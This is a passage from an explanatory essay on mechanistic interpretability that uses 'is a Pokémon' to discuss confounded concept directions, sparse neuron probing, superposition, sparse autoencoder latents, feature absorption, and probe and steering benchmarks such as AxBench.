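In the Pokémon example, the difference of means was exactly right because sentences with Pokémon were no more about video games than the others. Fel and colleagues state this as a condition: the concept has to vary independently of everything else in the data used to find the direction. In general, if the nuisance is higher by $m$ on average for Pokémon, then

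$$\Delta = (2, 0) + m\,u$$

More data only gives a more precise estimate of this mixture. With $m = 2$, the difference of means becomes $(3.2, 1.6)$, which is 27 degrees from the Pokémon direction. Steering along this difference adds video games as well as Pokémon.

The Fisher discriminant isn't immune either, but in this example it does better. It becomes $(1.664, -0.448)$, which is 15 degrees from the Pokémon direction on the other side. The AUROCs show what happens when the link between Pokémon and video games changes after training:

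| Video-game strength in the test sentences | Difference of means | Fisher discriminant |
|---|---|---|
| Higher for Pokémon, as in training | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Equal for both groups | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Higher for other words, by the same amount | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The discriminant can correct for the nuisance because the nuisance still varies within each group. If every Pokémon sentence were about video games to the same degree, and no other sentence were about them at all, the nuisance would add nothing to the within-class covariance. Both formulas would then give $(3.2, 1.6)$, and no other formula could do better, because nothing in the data would distinguish Pokémon from video games.

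The remedy is to collect data in which the concept no longer correlates with the confounding feature. Fel and colleagues computed their background direction from pictures of 64 birds, each shown over both land and water, so the kind of bird cancelled out. Marks and Tegmark combined statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" with their negations. A model may represent how closely Paris and France are associated. This association correlates with truth in the plain statements and with falsehood in the negated ones, so the two correlations tend to cancel in the combined data.

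In a Pokémon dataset with shared templates, the remaining nuisances are properties of the names. A researcher can see how much the choice of negatives matters by subtracting the averages for animals, Digimon and game characters separately from the Pokémon average. If the resulting directions have low cosines with each other, and each is stable when recomputed on new names, much of what each direction measures is how Pokémon differ from its comparison group.

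## What does sparse probing show about neurons?

A sparse probe is limited to a few coordinates of an activation, whereas the difference of means and an ordinary trained classifier give some weight to nearly all of them. If three neurons can recognise Pokémon almost as well as a whole layer, a researcher can study each one, see what else makes it fire, and switch it off. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes to look for over 100 features in seven language models.

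### Choosing the neurons

A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most $k$ nonzero weights. If $a_i$ is the vector of neuron activations for example $i$, training it means solving

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{loss}(w\cdot a_i+b,\;y_i)+\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert w\rVert_0\le k$$

where $\lVert w\rVert_0$ is the number of nonzero weights. Once we have picked the neurons, finding their weights is easy. Picking them is the hard part, because there are so many possible sets. A layer of Pythia 6.9B, the largest model in the study, has 16,384 neurons, which allows about 730 billion sets of three and $10^{19}$ sets of five. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case of it quickly.

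The simplest shortcut is to score each neuron separately, by how much its average activation differs between the two groups:

$$s_j=\left|\,\bar a_j^{\text{Pokémon}}-\bar a_j^{\text{other}}\,\right|$$

The researcher keeps the $k$ neurons with the highest scores and trains a logistic probe on them. Because each neuron is scored separately, this method can miss neurons that are useful only in combination. Suppose the two coordinates in the earlier video-game example were neurons. The second would score zero because its average is the same in both groups, but adding it to the first raised the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.88 by correcting for video games. The ranking can also pick two neurons that are almost copies of each other, even though the second adds little.

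Adaptive thresholding takes combinations of neurons into account. It trains a probe on many neurons, keeps the ones with the largest weights, retrains on those, and repeats with fewer neurons each time. Gurnee and colleagues went from 256 neurons down to one this way. A neuron that corrects for video games gets a sizeable weight and can be kept, but a neuron that is dropped early is never reconsidered.

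Optimal sparse probing looks for the best set and proves that it is the best. Let $s$ be a list of zeros and ones that marks the chosen neurons, and let $c(s)$ be the lowest penalised loss that a probe on those neurons can reach. One can extend $c$ to a convex (bowl-shaped) function, which lies above each of its tangent planes. Training a probe on one set $s_0$ therefore gives a lower bound for every other set:

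$$c(s)\ge c(s_0)+g_0\cdot(s-s_0)$$

where $g_0$ is the slope at $s_0$. The algorithm next tries the set for which the bounds so far allow the lowest loss, adds the plane from that set, and continues. Each plane cuts away sets that cannot win, hence the name "cutting-plane algorithm". When no set has a bound below the best loss found so far, the search is over.

The guarantee covers only the neurons given to the algorithm. To save time, Gurnee and colleagues ranked the neurons in each layer by mean difference and gave this algorithm only the top 50, while the other methods got the top 1,024. The neuron that corrects for video games would probably not have been on either list. The algorithm also often reached its one-minute time limit before finishing the proof, especially for larger $k$.

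In practice the choice of method mattered little. These are the average F1 scores on test data, using the best layer for each feature and model:

| How the neurons were chosen | F1 with 1 neuron | F1 with 8 neurons | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 s |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 s |
| Largest weights in a full probe | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 s |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53 s |

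The full probe in the third row had a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, which pushes many of them to zero. Gurnee and colleagues suggest using a fast ranking to find promising layers and neurons, then improving on it with the slower methods. Eight random neurons did surprisingly well, so a Pokémon study should include that baseline before interpreting an F1 of 0.75.

### Why the coordinates have to be neurons

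The value of $k$ depends on the choice of coordinates. The Pokémon direction $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ from the first example has two nonzero entries. We could rotate the residual stream to turn this direction into $(1, 0, 0)$ without changing the model's output, and a probe would then need only one coordinate. We therefore learn little about the model from finding that two coordinates of the stream carry the concept.

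You can't rotate feed-forward neurons this way, because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice, using activations from after $\sigma$ because the rest of the model receives those. In the early layers of Pythia 1B, the 50 neurons that best recognised a two-word phrase did better than the 50 best coordinates they got by multiplying the activations by a random matrix.

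A neuron $j$ still gives us a direction in the residual stream, that of its column $v_j$ of the output matrix $W_{\text{proj}}$. For a set $S$ of neurons, the candidate direction is that of

$$\sum_{j\in S}\delta_j v_j$$

where $\delta_j$ is the neuron's average activation on Pokémon minus its average on other words. This sum is the set's contribution to the difference of means in the stream. Using the probe's weights in place of $\delta_j$ would repeat the confusion between filters and patterns. The neuron that corrects for video games has a negative weight in the probe, but its $\delta_j$ is zero, so it adds nothing to the Pokémon direction.

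Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested single neurons in open models. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but their output columns worked about as well as trained steering vectors.

Multiplying a neuron's output column by the unembedding matrix also shows which next tokens it promotes. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that fire on the punctuation at the end of a sentence. These neurons made most capitalised tokens more likely, especially words like "However", and most lowercase tokens less likely. The lowercase exceptions included "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that the neurons also help the model write web addresses after a full stop.

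### "Social security" in three neurons

The study used EleutherAI's Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. One group of features was 21 two-word phrases that mean something different from their parts, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each phrase, the researchers collected 2,000 short passages that ended with it, 4,000 that ended with its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 that ended with its second word after a different first word. A probe that responded to "security" alone would therefore misclassify the passages where another word came before it.

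Many single neurons in the early layers passed this test almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also fired on many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Its 20 strongest activations in 10 billion tokens would have given a misleading picture of the neuron, because 16 of them were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe".

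A model can detect a phrase by combining several neurons, even if each one also responds to other things. In Pythia 1B, the researchers found three neurons in one layer that all fired on "social security". Each also fired on many other things, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of the three separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they observed. Suppose each neuron has an activation of 2 on the phrase and up to 4 on its other triggers (invented numbers). If no other phrase triggers more than one of the three, "social security" totals 6 and nothing else totals more than 4. Detection is also easier because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token, so the model never has to detect two at once.

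Gurnee and colleagues interpreted this as superposition in a real language model. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can have several meanings without superposition. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent two features along $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$. Both neurons would respond to both features, but the layer would hold no more features than it has dimensions. The argument for superposition therefore relies on comparing the number of features with the number of neurons. GPT-3, for example, probably has information about more people than it has neurons (roughly 5 million), and most of their names take at least two tokens.

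The weights give some further evidence. Suppose a model places $n$ features at equal distances around a circle of radius $\alpha$, and only one of them can be present at a time. It reads each feature by taking a dot product, adding an offset $b$ and setting negative results to zero. For the right feature to read 1 and all others 0, it needs

$$\alpha^2\left(1-\cos\frac{2\pi}{n}\right)=1\qquad\text{and}\qquad b=-\alpha^2\cos\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

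With five features, the weight vectors have a length of 1.2 and the offset is −0.45. With 100, the length is 22.5 and the offset is about −506. Crowding therefore requires long weight vectors and large negative offsets, and Gurnee and colleagues found that combination mostly in the first quarter of the feed-forward layers. This only suggests crowding in those layers, because the construction describes storage in the residual stream and other causes could produce the same weights.

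Early layers process "Pik" followed by "achu" much like "social" followed by "security". A sparse probe there would probably find a handful of neurons that respond to Pikachu and also to many unrelated phrases.

### Switching off a French neuron

The researchers found the middle-layer neurons that seem to have only one meaning by probing for properties of a whole text, such as its language, its programming language or the collection it came from. One neuron in Pythia 1B fired on the word "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use that word. Such neurons may help a model distinguish identical tokens that mean different things.

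To test whether the models used these neurons, Gurnee and colleagues set a neuron's activation to zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. In the 70M model, doing this to one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and hardly affected other languages. In the 6.9B model, it raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%. This is probably because many more neurons contribute to predicting French in the larger model, which has about 524,000 neurons compared with about 12,000 in the smaller one. A large model could therefore use a Pokémon neuron even if setting it to zero barely changed the model's predictions.

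The result was weaker for neurons that seemed to represent facts about people. When the researchers ablated single neurons for a person's gender or occupation, or for whether the person was alive, the model's answers to questions about these facts barely changed. Each neuron may only respond to a fact that the model computed in an earlier layer, or other neurons may have compensated for the ablated one.

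It is also very hard to show that a neuron has only one meaning. The French neuron fired on French names in non-French text, and many of the code neurons did not fire on code comments. A neuron might respond to something so rare that a random sample would probably not contain it.

Some features were not sparse. A probe for false statements did poorly with only a few neurons, and its accuracy kept improving until it reached 90% with about 1,024. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that the probe was detecting unexpected endings rather than falsehood. Prefixes and suffixes weren't sparse either, perhaps because a token's embedding already contains that information, so no neuron has to compute it.

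Larger models represented features more sparsely on average. Representations of programming languages and facts about people became sparser with size, those of parts of speech and two-word phrases stayed about the same, and those of some simple properties of the text became less sparse. For example, a small model may have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. If Pokémon follow this pattern, the clearest single Pokémon neuron may well be in a medium-sized model.

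### Three ways to need several neurons

Even if a probe with three neurons recognises Pokémon well and the best single neuron does so badly, the concept may not be in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues use the feature "is an athlete" to show why.

Sparse probing found neurons that responded to the names of particular kinds of athlete, such as baseball or basketball players. A probe could add up their activations to recognise athletes in general, even if the model had no feature for "athlete". The concept would then be a union of narrower features. A concept can also be a composition, which requires several features at once. For example, "living female soccer player" could combine one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer. A linear probe can express both unions and compositions. If three neurons are each either 0 or 1, their sum exceeds 0.5 when at least one is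 active and exceeds 2.5 only when all three are.

Pokémon have types, such as Water and Fire, which offer an obvious way to split the category. With three neurons, the possibilities look like this:

| Explanation | Squirtle (Water) | Charmander (Fire) | What else activates the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | All three fire | All three fire | Unrelated things, different for each neuron |
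| Union of types | Only the Water neuron fires | Only the Fire neuron fires | Possibly water or fire in general |
| Composition | All three fire | All three fire | One sensible property each, such as "creature" or "video game" |

Checking which neurons fire together can therefore distinguish a union from superposition. For each athlete, only one of the sport neurons fired. The test would be harder to interpret for Pokémon because many have two types. Bulbasaur, for example, is both Grass and Poison, so it should activate two neurons.

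Neurons that fire together on Pokémon text could reflect either superposition or composition, so one has to check what other text they fire on. If the first also fires on Digimon and dragons, the second on Mario and the third on anime, the probe has combined broader concepts into "is a Pokémon", and it might well classify a Digimon as a Pokémon.

The athlete neurons show that this wider check is worth making even for a union. When the researchers averaged each neuron's activation for each token in the vocabulary, they found that most of these neurons responded to anything connected with their sport. The one for ice hockey players seemed to be a neuron for Canada.

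Even if a probe scores well with three neurons, other neurons may also carry the concept. If ten neurons all signal Pokémon equally well, a sparse probe can use one and leave out the rest. Gurnee and colleagues recommend removing the chosen neurons and probing again until the remaining neurons no longer help identify the concept. Skipping this step in an ablation could lead researchers to conclude wrongly that the model doesn't use the concept.

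### Too broad or too narrow

A neuron's mistakes also give clues to what it represents. In an invented example, a test set contains 1,000 Pokémon, 200 Digimon and 800 other words. One neuron fires on 980 of the Pokémon, 190 of the Digimon and 10 of the other words. Its recall is 98% but its precision is only 83%, so it probably represents something broader, such as collectable monsters. A second neuron fires on 140 Pokémon, all of them Water types, and on 2 of the other words. Its precision is 99% but its recall is 14%, which suggests that it represents something narrower.

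Low precision can also mean that the neuron has several unrelated meanings. All the neurons for two-word phrases had higher recall than precision. Reading the false positives usually shows whether they are related to the concept. For example, Digimon are obviously related to Pokémon, but "Schönhe" has no connection with prime factors.

The model's categories may not match any that we have names for. In Pythia 6.9B, researchers probing for passive verbs found a neuron that fired on all of them, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some other participles. When they probed for verbs, they found another neuron that fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones.

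Precision and recall both depend on the dataset and the threshold. If the dataset had no Digimon, the first neuron in the example would have a precision of 99% and would look like a Pokémon neuron. Raising the threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall, so a neuron that fires weakly on most Pokémon and strongly on Water types can look like a general Pokémon neuron at a low threshold and a Water-type neuron at a high one.

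### Do most neurons have one job after all?

For several years after 2023, much of the field thought neurons mixed too many concepts to study directly and turned to sparse autoencoders instead. Researchers can also use sparse probes to search the latents of these autoencoders. In 2026, several groups argued that this view of neurons had been too pessimistic.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked at how many neurons a model needs for one task. Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between the singular and plural of a verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". The researchers selected a set of neurons $C$, called a circuit, and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average. With $m$ as the model's preference for the correct verb form, they measured

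$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model})-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ means that every neuron has its average value. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to the perfect score of 1. When they instead replaced only those neurons with their averages, the preference almost disappeared. The model has about 459,000 neurons.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look much less sparse than autoencoder latents, partly because they used the output of the feed-forward block, after $W_{\text{proj}}$, where single coordinates mean as little as they do in the residual stream. Using the activations before $W_{\text{proj}}$ made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's influence removed the remaining difference. This shows that few neurons matter for this task. It doesn't show that each has only one meaning, because the test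 sentences all followed four simple templates and may not have included other things those neurons respond to.

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, released in October 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a bolder claim. It estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open model, have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. Neurons in many current models multiply two readings of the residual stream, so their activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two signs push the stream in opposite directions. A neuron may therefore have two different jobs even if each of its poles has only one.

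Cammarata thinks that most apparent mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. One neuron began by detecting "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up firing on "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Another fired on "pr", on strings of encoded characters and on some Bengali text. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, quotes Cammarata's explanation that the strings and the Bengali also turned out to be "pr" words once decoded or translated.

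Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis and the audits as preliminary. He also says the percentage depends on how weak a neuron's activations can be and still be included, and on what counts as one thing. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

Many readers compared the 90% with Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI, which could interpret only 1.7% of neurons. Mowshowitz objects that the two numbers don't measure the same thing, and they also come from different models. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison. In GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. Since the model is the same, the change must come from better tools or a looser standard.

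According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2023 sparse probing study who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought it defined a single meaning too loosely. He thought several of its examples still looked polysemantic, and he doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a related problem: neurons may look simpler or more complicated depending on the prompts used.

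Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer numbers for a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks, called experts. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using only that description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, just as "window" and "Tuesday" are easy negatives for a Pokémon probe. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

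The 92.2% figure doesn't hold for all models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons per token each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose about twentyfold because larger models have many more neurons. A researcher explaining one prediction of a larger model therefore has more neurons to examine, even if each is easier to understand.

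The disagreement depends partly on whether one looks at what activates a neuron or at what it adds to the stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires both on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the Gospel writer John. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, most of which represented related concepts. This is consistent with the small effect of ablating one French neuron in Pythia 6.9B.

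None of these studies refutes the result for "social security", which came from the early layers of smaller and older models. But they make it more plausible that a large current model has a neuron whose main function is to respond to Pokémon. By Cammarata's way of counting, a neuron that fired on Pikachu, Poké Balls, Ash and the trading cards would have one main function. It would still misclassify the related words among the negative examples if used as a probe for "is a Pokémon".

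## Can the direction be found without labelled examples?

Finding the direction with a difference of means or a trained classifier requires someone to choose the concept "is a Pokémon" and label examples of it. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations, and researchers can search that dictionary for a latent that marks Pokémon. Several language models have latents labelled as marking Pokémon, but checking whether such a label is right requires labelled examples.

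### Rewriting activations as short sums

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Given an activation $h$, an encoder computes the strength of every latent:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents' directions $d_i$, each of length 1:

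$$\hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + z_1d_1 + z_2d_2 + z_3d_3 + \dots$$

Training adjusts the directions, the encoder weights and the offsets $b$ to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\,(z_1 + z_2 + z_3 + \dots)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 or sparsity penalty, grows with the total strength of the latents, so most of them end up at exactly zero for any given token. The directions need a fixed length, or training could shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

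If the model uses superposition, the dictionary needs more directions than the activation has coordinates. Bricken and colleagues tried dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 directions. When there are more directions than coordinates, there are infinitely many ways to write an activation as a sum of them, and the penalty favours sums with few active latents. The researchers worried that stronger algorithms might recover features that the model can't access, so they used an encoder with one matrix and a ReLU, which is about as powerful as the model's own feed-forward layer.

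The training uses no Pokémon labels, so a latent starts as an unnamed number in a list. The usual way to name it, as Google's PAIR research group describes, is to collect texts that activate it and ask a language model what the texts have in common.

### Latent 11952

GPT-2 small is a 2019 model from OpenAI with 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) provides an autoencoder for each layer, trained on 300 million tokens of web text. Each autoencoder has 24,576 latents, or 32 per residual stream dimension.

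Latent 11952 of the first autoencoder corresponds to Pokémon. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, gives it two automatic labels, "references to capturing or interacting with Pokémon" and "references to Pokémon and related characters". It is active on 0.043% of tokens, or about 1,350 of the 3.1 million in the site's sample. The site also multiplies the latent's direction by the unembedding matrix to show which tokens the latent promotes. The highest scores include " Pokemon" (3.62), " Poke" (2.08), " Pikachu" (1.87) and " Kirby" (1.69).

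This looks like the direction we want, but the autoencoder reads the stream before the first block. At that point, the stream contains only the current token's embedding and a vector for its position. No attention block has yet brought in anything from other tokens, so the latent can't respond to somebody capturing a Pokémon, and the first label must be wrong. It can't distinguish Persian the Pokémon from a Persian carpet either. If the tokenizer splits "Bulbasaur" into pieces, the latent has to judge each piece by itself. (GPT-2's vocabulary happens to include " Pikachu" as a single token.)

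GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the promoted tokens are also roughly those whose own embeddings lie furthest along the direction. The list shows that related tokens share a direction in the embedding, much as related words did in the word vectors of 2013. Pikachu is the only Pokémon in the top ten. The others are spellings or fragments of the word "Pokémon", except for Kirby, the hero of another series of Nintendo games. Tokens that occur in similar texts tend to get similar embeddings, which would explain why Kirby is there. Latent 11952 is therefore evidence of a direction for vocabulary connected with Pokémon, but it doesn't show that the model works out from context whether something is a Pokémon.

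### What would a middle-layer latent have to do?

A latent in a middle layer could show this, but only if it distinguishes uses of the same token, which an embedding can't do. It should be active on "saur" at the end of "Bulbasaur" but not at the end of a dinosaur's name. It should be active on "Persian" when the sentence is about the Pokémon, but not when it is about the carpet or the language. To represent the category and not the topic, the latent should also be inactive on Kirby, Agumon, Ash and "Poké Ball".

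Nobody seems to have published such tests for a Pokémon latent, and the available evidence suggests that such a latent represents the topic of Pokémon rather than the concept "is a Pokémon". In Bloom's autoencoder for the residual stream after eight blocks, Neuronpedia lists a latent labelled "Pokémon-related terms and descriptions, specifically Charizard". It is active on 0.117% of tokens, nearly three times as many as latent 11952. It promotes " Pikachu", but also " Poison" and " Fairy" (two Pokémon types), " Misty" (a human character) and " EVs" (hidden statistics in the games). All of these words might come next in a text about Pokémon.

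Gemma 3 27B, a much larger model from Google, has a latent at layer 40 that promotes "Pokémon" in several spellings and in Japanese, according to Neuronpedia. This suggests that the latent represents something less tied to spelling. But promoted tokens only show how a latent affects the output, so finding out what it detects requires looking at the texts that activate it.

Automatic labels can be badly wrong. Neuronpedia gives one latent at layer 9 of GPT-2 small two labels, one about fictional characters, "particularly those related to Pokémon", and one about variations of the word "Char". The latent promotes "coal", "acters", "isma" and "izard", so it evidently helps to complete words that begin with "Char", including Charizard. Neuronpedia also has a label about the Pokémon Clefairy for a latent in Gemma 2B that promotes " Clemson" and " Clement". A third latent has a label about catching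 Charmeleon and healing in Pokémon Centers, but according to Neuronpedia it is active on 3.8% of all tokens, far too many for a latent that responds only to Pokémon.

### How a latent can miss Pikachu

Even a correctly labelled latent may respond to only part of its category. One reason is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary has several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single broad latent. For example, a larger dictionary might have one latent for Water types and another for Fire types. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a small l. They added latents to a sparse probe one at a time, and counted a split when another latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. Splitting is usually manageable, because one can find the narrow latents and combine them.

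Feature absorption is harder to notice. The general latent appears to work, but it is inactive on some members of the category because more specific latents have taken over its job. Invented numbers show why training favours this. Suppose that being a Pokémon adds $(1, 0)$ to an activation and being Pikachu adds a further $(0, 1)$. Bulbasaur's activation is then $(1, 0)$ and Pikachu's is $(1, 1)$. The autoencoder has two latents, and it can rebuild Pikachu perfectly in two ways:

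| Dictionary | Pokémon latent on Pikachu | Pikachu latent on Pikachu | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ | 1 | 1 | $2\lambda$ |
| Directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$ | 0 | 1.41 | $1.41\lambda$ |

The second dictionary has a lower penalty, so training pushes the autoencoder toward it. The encoder can easily implement it by computing the Pokémon latent as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2)$, which is 1 for Bulbasaur and 0 for Pikachu. The Pokémon latent then responds to every Pokémon except Pikachu. This works because every Pikachu is a Pokémon, so the Pikachu latent can always include the general direction. When Chanin and colleagues simulated four features, the autoencoder recovered all of them perfectly if they occurred independently, but absorption appeared if one feature occurred only together with another.

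They found the same thing in Gemma 2 2B, where they studied first letters because the correct labels are certain. The main latent for S was active on most tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but on " short" a latent for the word "short" was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But its activation on " short" was about five times the main latent's usual activation, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

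Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds that other groups had released, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. On average, none of the first-letter latents performed as well as an ordinary logistic probe. The risk of absorption is probably highest for famous Pokémon species, because a species has to be common in the training text to get its own latent.

Absorption does less harm if the aim is to find a direction. In both the invented example and the simulation, the general latent keeps the correct decoder direction, and only its encoder has a gap. Pikachu's activation still has a dot product of 1 with $(1, 0)$, although the latent's strength is 0. But the Pikachu latent's direction is a mixture, 45 degrees away from the direction that being Pikachu adds.

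### Do latents make better probes?

If a dictionary already contains a good Pokémon latent, a researcher should need only a few labelled examples to pick it out, whereas an ordinary probe has to learn thousands of weights. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether autoencoders give this advantage, using 113 yes-or-no tasks such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline made the front page.

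For each task, they took Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token and trained five ordinary kinds of probe on it, including logistic regression and a small neural network. For the autoencoder probes, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic probe on those. To test whether the autoencoder probes would help a researcher who could already use the other five, they picked the probe with the best validation score, with and without the autoencoder probes among the options, and compared the test scores.

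With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would choose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score would fall slightly. Autoencoders also didn't improve the average score when there were as few as two training examples, or when the classes were as unbalanced as 5% to 95%. When the researchers corrupted some training labels, a plain logistic probe did at least as well as an autoencoder probe.

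Autoencoder probes also often performed worse when the text changed. One latent detected English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French. The latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. A latent that detects "Charmander" could fail in the same way on "Salamèche", the Pokémon's French name, so latents need the translation test as much as probes do.

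An earlier result from Anthropic slightly favoured autoencoders, and Kantamneni and colleagues think weak baselines may explain it. When they took each latent's maximum over the whole text, autoencoder probes beat probes on the last token in 19.6% of the datasets they tried. When they added attention probes to the baselines, the figure fell to 8.7%.

Latents did help expose a flaw in one dataset. The best latent for telling AI-written text from human text responded mainly to punctuation, and the AI texts ended in a full stop more often. But running the logistic probe over ordinary text revealed the same flaw. The researchers point out that probing is only one use of autoencoders, and that even a dictionary of the model's true features might not improve probes much. More recent autoencoder designs haven't clearly improved them either. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared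 a new training method with the standard one on the same number of tasks, using one matched pair of autoencoders, and found no gain for sparse probes.

### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on both detection and steering in two sizes of Gemma 2. Its 500 concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for the models' latents. The training data for each concept consisted of 72 texts expressing it, written by a language model, and 72 ordinary responses. The test data also included hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For Pokémon, a hard negative could be a text about Persian carpets, since Persian is also the name of a Pokémon.

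To measure steering, the researchers added each direction to the activations while the model answered unrelated instructions. A language model then rated the answers from 0 to 2 for whether they contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a low rating on any of them pulls it down sharply. These are averages over the models and layers:

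| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Latent chosen by its automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

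The difference of means detected concepts as well as any method, and steered better than the latents or the linear probe. The probe detected concepts well but steered poorly, which fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that good detectors often steer poorly. They measured much lower AUROCs for the difference of means, but AxBench's concepts were probably easier to detect, since word counts alone reached an AUROC of 0.914.

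The two rows for latents show how much the choice of latent matters. A latent chosen by its label scored only 0.695, even though the list of concepts came from those labels. Using the training examples to choose a latent raised the score to 0.917, so many of the labels must have been poor descriptions. Wu and colleagues accept that this explains part of the autoencoders' weak results. But this method used the same labelled examples as the difference of means and still gave a slightly worse detector.

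Choosing latents by how well they detect a concept did not improve steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) suggests this is because most latents in Gemma 2 either respond to a concept in the input or promote it in the output, and few do both. Latents selected by their effect on the output steered better than the other direction-based methods at layer 31 of the 9B model, and at layer 20 they reached 90.7% of the best method's score. So AxBench underestimated how well latents can steer, but not how hard it is to pick one by its label.

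The difference of means is therefore the better starting point for a concept we can already name and label, such as "is a Pokémon". Autoencoders are more useful for finding directions that nobody thought to look for.

### When one direction swamps the rest

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that a few coordinates of the residual stream can take enormous values. Delisle and Tan (2026) showed in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that these values distort both how researchers judge autoencoders and which latents they pick out. In the middle layers of the ten models tested, a single direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the activations.

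An autoencoder can explain nearly all the variance by rebuilding little more than the one direction that holds most of it. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance in all other directions, which most likely include any Pokémon direction.

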